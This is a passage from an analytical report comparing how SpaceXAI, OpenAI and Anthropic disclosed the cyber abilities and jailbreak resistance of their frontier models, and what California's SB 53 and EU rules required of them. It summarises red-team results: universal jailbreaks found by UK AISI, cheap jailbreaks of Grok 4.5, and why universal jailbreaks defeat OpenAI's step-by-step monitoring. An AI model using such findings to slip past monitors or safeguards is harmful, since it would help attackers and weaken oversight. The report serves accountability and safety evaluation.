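SpaceXAI was more prompt with its next model, Grok 4.6, whose card is dated the day of the model's release. It added CVE-Bench and SecureCodeReview to the cyber section and brought back the WMDP cyber questions, which it placed in the biology and chemistry section. SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6's gains were mainly in defence. The results are consistent with this, as the score rose by 9.3 points on SecureCodeReview, 4.6 on CVE-Bench and less than one on CyberGym. Still, the increase on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, was about 13% of Grok 4.5's score. SpaceXAI gives no margins of error for CVE-Bench or SecureCodeReview.

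Grok 4.5 scored about eight points below Grok 4.20 on WMDP, which is odd for a much newer model built for programming. SpaceXAI may have changed the test set-up, or the new base model may have retained fewer of the kinds of facts that multiple-choice questions test. Either way, the score is a poor guide to what the model can do as an agent.

SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and wrote that they "corroborated" its cyber results. It published none of their numbers and did not name them in that passage. On an acknowledgements page, it thanks 14 companies for running benchmarks and sharing results, but it doesn't say there which of them, if any, tested hacking ability. The cyber section also gives no risk threshold, although the section on biology and chemistry refers to thresholds in the company's framework.

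Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* includes no security results, but it links to a model card that covers safeguard evaluations. Grok 4.7 has a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and a longer reinforcement learning run, and its score on a test of multi-hour terminal work rose from 20.3% to 37.6%. It is therefore probably better at hacking too, so the Grok 4.6 cyber figures can't be assumed to apply to it.

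### Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards

| | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of card | 14 July, six days after release | 9 July, for general release | 9 June, for release |
| Main tests of cyber ability | one | six | four |
| Outside testers of cyber ability | none mentioned | Irregular and UK AISI | UK AISI |
| Outside testers of safeguards | none mentioned | UK AISI and four private teams | UK AISI, Gray Swan contestants and several firms |
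| Cyber risk level | none stated | High, below Critical | Tier 1 of 2 |
| Conclusion | most useful to defenders | safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | jailbreaks extremely difficult but possible |

(UK AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute. Irregular is a company that tests AI models' offensive abilities.)

At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview to a small group of trusted partners, and it published a card for that stage too.

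OpenAI rates a model as High capability if it removes an existing bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model could develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. To rule out Critical, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol attack widely used, hardened software in campaigns lasting several days. Sol found promising memory errors and built parts of exploits, but never produced a complete working exploit chain.

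Anthropic uses two tiers and placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, the lower one. A Tier 1 model gives attackers meaningful technical help with known techniques but still needs people to complete large operations, while a Tier 2 model runs them by itself and develops new methods. Both companies chose their own thresholds and judged their own models against them, so the labels aren't independent findings. Still, the labels are claims that later evidence could contradict, unlike SpaceXAI's remark about defenders.

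Anthropic's tests also show that models with similar CyberGym scores can differ greatly in their ability to write exploits. Opus 4.8 scored only about six points lower than Mythos 5 on CyberGym. Anthropic gave both models known crashes in Firefox 147 and asked them to build an exploit for the browser's JavaScript engine, which ran without the browser's usual sandbox. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Grok 4.5's CyberGym score falls between theirs, so it is consistent with either very weak or very strong exploit writing.

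Outside testers confirmed some of the rivals' abilities, and the companies published the results even though they make the models look more dangerous. UK AISI found that Sol completed the institute's 32-step corporate network attack in seven of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in six. It judged that both could attack small, poorly defended company networks once inside. OpenAI also reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges from Irregular that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products.

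### How the rivals tested their safeguards

OpenAI used CyberGym to measure how much ability a model keeps when jailbroken. It first tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search with blocking switched off. Sol scored 83.0%, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model initially solved 10.0% of the tasks, and it solved none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. SpaceXAI had both CyberGym and a collection of jailbreaks, so it could have run the same experiment on Grok 4.5.

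OpenAI's monitoring system, which scans conversations and can block dangerous answers, caught 80.6% of the high-risk activity in a deliberately difficult set of cyber examples. OpenAI argues that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, which makes it much harder to evade the safeguards repeatedly. If an attack needed only five steps and each had an independent 19.4% chance of slipping through, all five would do so about once in 3,600 attempts. A universal jailbreak defeats this protection because the same trick can work at every step.

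UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked for long agentic tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received before launch, but the institute expected to find more.

FAR.AI later tried 1,500 fixed attacks on Sol and found no universal jailbreak. This is compatible with UK AISI's result, because UK AISI could adapt its attacks and see the safety monitor's reasoning, which ordinary attackers cannot see.

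UK AISI needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single cyber questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps as an agent, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. Anthropic also reported that about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty produced two jailbreaks for individual tasks and no universal one. The bounty is weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests, because contestants attacked similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and could not automate their attempts through an API or rewind a conversation after a block.

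These tests don't establish whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol has stronger safeguards. UK AISI warned against comparing its Fable 5 findings with its tests of other models, because the testing time was short and the methods were new. Customers can still learn from the cards what kinds of attack succeeded and roughly how long they took, but SpaceXAI published neither for Grok 4.5.

### Who could use the full model

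SpaceXAI wrote in the July card that it did not restrict any legitimate use. It also promised to "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models", which still allows refusals.

Anthropic shows users a message when it switches them from Fable 5 to another model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai. A detector looks for signs of cyber work in Fable 5's internal activity, and a second model decides whether to block the conversation. If it does, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights (the numbers that training produces), but Mythos 5 lacks these cyber blocks. Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners that defend critical software.

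In June, Anthropic announced that it would alter some requests about developing frontier AI models without telling the user. The restriction did not concern cybersecurity. Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours after strong criticism, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If SpaceXAI's promise was aimed at Anthropic, it described a practice that Anthropic had abandoned a month earlier.

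OpenAI let ordinary users ask for help with debugging and with looking for vulnerabilities under human direction, but blocked large-scale automated vulnerability research and the building of chained exploits. People and organisations that verified their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme could get more help with tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. OpenAI continued to monitor verified users and still blocked the most dangerous requests. In ChatGPT and Codex, users could retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

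SpaceXAI describes no access tier for vetted users in the cards for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6. Defenders therefore don't have to apply for access, but the company has only the conversation to help it distinguish them from attackers. The Grok 4.6 card keeps the Grok 4.5 card's promise about silent fallback but omits the sentence about not restricting any legitimate use.

### The argument over restricting defenders

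Cisco's security research group, Talos, has complained that restrictions on AI models slow incident response. Suppose a company finds a strange script running on its server and needs to know what the script does and which other machines it has reached. A classifier might block an employee who pastes in the script and asks how it works, because the request can look like one from an attacker trying to improve malicious code. The block would delay the response while the intruder is still inside.

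OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can cause friction for harmless users and that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work. To address this, it lets defenders get verified in advance through a programme whose covered uses include malware analysis. That works well for a large security firm, but a small company that has never had an incident probably won't have applied.

Mowshowitz defends Anthropic's limits on different grounds, arguing that without the safeguards Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 to the public, and users would have had to use Opus for every query. The safeguards triggered on roughly 5% of a user's ordinary queries, and those users got Opus 4.8, which was already available to them. This argument is persuasive for most customers, but an incident responder's questions are nearly all about security. In Anthropic's own test, the safeguards flagged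 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns. A responder doing similar work could lose access to the stronger model in the middle of an investigation. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, which may be a problem for someone handling a confidential breach.

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. An analysis published by Epoch AI argues that the most capable models have so far been mainly good for cybersecurity, probably because access to them has been limited. It cites a large increase in serious vulnerabilities disclosed and patched. This evidence is indirect, since it doesn't show how many flaws attackers found first or how quickly users installed the patches.

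A head start also ends when a comparable model without restrictions appears. Epoch AI cites estimates that GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download, matched the cyber ability of Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. The gap may be longer for Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, which seem to be ahead of the earlier trend.

Grok 4.5 could shorten that head start, since FAR.AI found jailbreaks for it cheaply. How much depends on whether the model can write exploits as well as Mythos 5 or only about as well as Opus 4.8, and SpaceXAI's tests don't show which. If it is closer to Mythos 5, attackers whom Anthropic turns away can easily use Grok 4.5 instead. Otherwise, open access does less harm and the complaint about slow incident response matters more.

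### Access rules since July

OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened some of their restrictions on defenders. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses security researchers' requests far less often than the standard model (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox. Google fixed the problem. OpenAI still rated the model High, below Critical. The discovery shows that the model can help with serious attacks on hardened software, but because people were directing the work, the discovery does not by itself meet OpenAI's definition of Critical.

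GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses fewer requests than ordinary Sol, but The Next Web reported that it did worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter write-ups. Sol also did better on ExploitBench in the standard setting when researchers used it through Daybreak Blue, another of OpenAI's cyber offerings. OpenAI said a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber would follow, so it too released a model with strong hacking skills before publishing its card, though it had published the tests of the closely related Sol a month earlier.

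Anthropic made a smaller change with Fable 5.1 later in the year. Its safeguards are meant to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's, but they now let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. The badge printer's maintainer can therefore ask Fable 5.1 to find the missing length check, though the safeguards would presumably still block a request to turn the flaw into an exploit.

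## What the law and SpaceXAI's own framework required

California requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a report on each new model no later than its release. SpaceXAI dated the Grok 4.5 card six days after the launch, so it may have missed that deadline. Whether it did depends mainly on how much computing power went into the model and whether SpaceXAI had already published an equivalent report elsewhere on its website. Federal review was voluntary. SpaceXAI's own framework required it to test the model before release but not to publish the results.

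### Whether California's law covered Grok 4.5

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models and convened a working group to rethink the approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

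SpaceXAI has not published Grok 4.5's training compute, but in the Grok 4.6 card it calls the model family "1.5T-scale", presumably meaning 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A common estimate of pretraining compute is six operations per token for each parameter in use, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Pretraining alone would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 111 trillion tokens if a tenth of the parameters were in use, or about 33 trillion if a third were.

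xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens, so these figures don't show which side of the line Grok 4.5 falls on. Its long reinforcement learning runs could also have added a lot.

The company appears to consider itself covered by the California law. In the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) wrote that the document complied with the law. The Grok 4.20 model card from April also has headings for supported languages, output modalities, and intended uses and restrictions, which closely match the law's list of required contents. But the duty to report applies only to frontier models, and a company that is a frontier developer because of one model can release another that falls below the threshold.

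The revenue condition is easier to assess, because it includes affiliates' revenue and SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses earn billions of dollars a year. If Grok 4.5 passed the compute threshold, SpaceXAI almost certainly had to meet the stricter requirements for large developers. Cursor may have had duties too, since it helped train the model and was still a separate company in July. The law doesn't specify how two companies that train a model together should divide the reporting.

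### What a developer must publish, and when

The law requires a developer to publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model, with no grace period. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. SpaceXAI and Cursor were selling Grok 4.5 to customers on 8 July, which fits this definition.

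A model card can serve as the report if it has the required contents. SpaceXAI's card has some of them.

| Required in the report | Grok 4.5 card of 14 July |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | links to SpaceXAI's site |
| Way for a person to contact the developer | none given |
| Release date | none given, only the date of the card |
| Supported languages | none listed |
| Output modalities | "primarily" text |
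| Intended uses and restrictions | given, with a link to the usage policy |
| Large developers: catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, and their results | cyber, biology and chemistry results, not linked to the framework |
| Large developers: extent of outside evaluators' involvement | none mentioned for safety |
| Large developers: other steps taken under the framework | none mentioned |

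The SpaceXAI revision of 20 July has the same gaps. Some of the missing details are trivial, and one of them, the release date, was in the launch post. But a reader can't tell from the card whether outsiders tested the safeguards, which the law specifically requires large developers to disclose. Developers may redact material for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety if they describe what they redacted and why, but the card describes no redactions.

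The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For hacking, the model must also carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed Grok 4.5 step by step through a network break-in, the attack would fall outside this part of the definition, however much the model helped.

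SB 53 therefore did not require SpaceXAI to publish a CyberGym score or a jailbreak rate. It requires large developers to summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their own frameworks. A cyber-range test would be much more relevant to the legal definition of catastrophic risk than a test of reproducing crashes, but SpaceXAI did not publish one. Its remark about defenders is the closest it came to a conclusion about this risk.

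### The allegation that SpaceXAI broke the law

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by failing to publish a transparency report alongside Grok 4.5. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reported this but did not mention the card of 14 July. No authority appears to have ruled on the argument.

The allegation about timing is plausible, since the first known card came out after the release. Settling it would require SpaceXAI's training records, to check whether training Grok 4.5 took more than 10²⁶ operations, and archived copies of the company's website from 8 July. An earlier version of the card or a separate page with the required contents would refute the allegation. The launch post would not be enough for a large developer, because it did not cover catastrophic risk.

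SpaceXAI did have one formal disclosure ready by then, the summary of training content that EU law requires. The summary is dated 8 July, but that doesn't prove when the company put it online. It covers the training data, so it could not have replaced the safety report.

The transparency report has to be public, so a confidential filing would not have been enough. Large developers must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. SpaceXAI could argue that the state law did not apply because federal law overrode it or because it strictly conflicted with a federal contract. There is no public sign that the company has made either argument.

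Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the penalties apply only to large developers. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would hardly matter to SpaceX, which had just agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor's maker. A public finding of a violation could matter more to the business customers SpaceXAI was trying to win.

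In February, the Midas Project had made a different complaint, claiming that OpenAI failed to follow its own safety commitments when it released a coding model with High cyber capability (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 makes such commitments binding on large developers, so a company can be fined for breaking promises that the law did not require it to make. This also applies to SpaceXAI's framework.

### What SpaceXAI's framework says about hacking

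xAI (2026) put a new version of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework into effect on 30 June, eight days before the launch. This version treats cyberattacks by malicious users as one of four main risk areas, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

The company became much more worried about hacking between December and June. The December version of its framework relied on the Grok 4 card's argument that the company's models were less capable at hacking than a human professional. In June, the company wrote that frontier models working as agents could already provide "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing exploits and running attack campaigns. That statement was about frontier models in general, and Grok 4.5 was about to become one.

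The June framework lists several safeguards against this risk. xAI promises to test strictly how well its models can hack when acting as agents, to test them with public and private jailbreaks, and to train them to refuse requests for offensive hacking. It also says it secures its systems with "moderation filters and monitoring of production deployments". This statement is the best evidence that SpaceXAI was monitoring use of its models in July, since neither version of the card mentions such monitoring.

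SpaceXAI's API blocked none of the harmful cyber requests in FAR.AI's tests, which is hard to reconcile with a strong filter. This doesn't prove a breach of the framework, because xAI never promised a cyber filter on every product. Its general list of safeguards includes filters only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the whole list is qualified with "as appropriate".

### Thresholds and publication

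The December version set two numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions in biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. It set no such limit for hacking, although xAI named CyBench and the WMDP cyber questions as the tests it would use.

The June version has no numerical limits and names no benchmarks. xAI says it reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, adds a safety margin and makes an overall judgement, but it doesn't publish the tiers. Outsiders therefore can't work out what CyberGym score or rate of harmful compliance would have stopped the release of Grok 4.5.

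A company could reasonably drop numerical limits because benchmarks go out of date quickly, as CyBench did, and because a limit on one test can miss dangers that the test doesn't measure. A numerical limit can also guarantee little, since a model could lie 49% of the time and still pass the old MASK limit. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework also has a reason to avoid numbers, because it is harder to prove that it broke a vague promise.

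SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic capabilities. It doesn't require numerical thresholds, so a court would have to decide whether the June version of the framework is specific enough. The law also requires the developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The December version had a section on third-party review, and the June version dropped it.

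A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For a change that took effect on 30 June, the deadline would have been 30 July. The June framework says in general terms that xAI may change its approach as it gains experience, but doesn't explain why the limits were removed. SpaceXAI may have published an explanation elsewhere.

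xAI had made only a weak promise to publish results. In December, it wrote that it "may publish" certain information, including benchmark results shared with "relevant audiences" after major releases. In June, it wrote only that it would document the results of its risk assessments. The framework therefore did not require the company to publish the July card at all, though the law may have.

### Did the card report results against the framework?

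Neither version of the Grok 4.5 card cites the framework, although the Grok 4.20 card did three months earlier. The SpaceXAI card describes the model's biology and chemistry knowledge as "sub-threshold" but doesn't say what the threshold is. It doesn't mention a threshold for hacking.

Grok 4.5 would probably have met both old limits. It failed to refuse 2.1% of dangerous biology requests and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry requests, below the December maximum of 5%. Its dishonesty rate on a modified MASK was 0.67%. The comparison is approximate because the test sets may differ from those xAI had in mind in December. xAI never set a limit for cyber, but Grok 4.5's HackerBench rate of 7.8% would have exceeded a 5% limit.

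SpaceXAI's framework makes risk evaluations "a precondition for release" and allows a release only if the company has judged the risks acceptable. If SpaceXAI followed these rules, it had finished its cyber assessment by 8 July and was late only in writing it up or publishing it. If it ran the tests after that date, it may have broken the framework, which could be a separate violation of SB 53. Dated test logs would show when it ran them.

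There is some reason to doubt that the company follows its policy. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reports that in 2025 the watchdog AI Lab Watch accused xAI of violating an earlier version of the policy with Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model xAI released soon after publishing it. SB 53 was not yet in force, so a violation would not have broken state law.

### Federal review was voluntary

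A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a voluntary process for the government to review models before release, so SpaceXAI could have released Grok 4.5 without a review and still complied with the order. The order also provided for a benchmark to determine which models have high cyber capability, but the benchmark is classified, so the public can't compare its cutoff with Grok 4.5's published scores.

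The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, also works through voluntary agreements. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Such an agreement lets the center test models, but doesn't show that it tested any particular model or approved its release.

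No public record appears to show that the government reviewed Grok 4.5 before release or designated it as having high cyber capability. SpaceXAI mentions neither in its cards. The government may have reviewed the model privately, especially since the results could be classified, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that no review took place.

By contrast, the government's request that OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 was public. The government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government on cyber risks. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over similar concerns, and Anthropic later released them again.

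Grok 4.5 went on general sale the day before GPT-5.6 did, with no known request to hold it back, although its CyberGym score was close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Sol may be much better at writing exploits, so the similar scores don't show that the government treated equally dangerous models differently. The government may have tested Grok 4.5 and found it less capable, or may never have tested it. If it made no request because it hadn't tested the model, the public learned less about Grok 4.5 than about the models the government worried about.

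### The EU's rules and the later European release

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must use an official template, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The summary covers the sources of the data and doesn't include cyber test results. Developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, must also test those models, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks they find. Most of the resulting documents go to regulators, so a company could meet these duties without publishing a CyberGym score.

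A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. One of its measures asks for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The June framework borrows much of its language from the code's safety chapter but publishes no such threshold.

xAI states that it has not signed the code, according to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. The statement appears alongside one about honouring website owners' opt-outs, so it may refer to the copyright chapter. In 2025, the company had said that it would sign only the safety and security chapter.

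In the training summary, xAI gives 14 July as the date Grok 4.5 would enter the EU market, and the model card has the same date. SpaceXAI may have prepared the card for the European launch, which would explain the six-day gap. No source confirms this, and SpaceXAI has not said that EU rules delayed the European release. The training summary probably did not cause the delay, since xAI had dated it 8 July. Safety documents for regulators could have taken longer, or the delay could have had nothing to do with AI rules.

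The EU duty to publish a training summary already applied to new models in July, but enforcement, and with it the threat of penalties, began only on 2 August, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Maynard searched later in July and found no reaction to the Grok 4.5 summary from the Commission or its AI Office.
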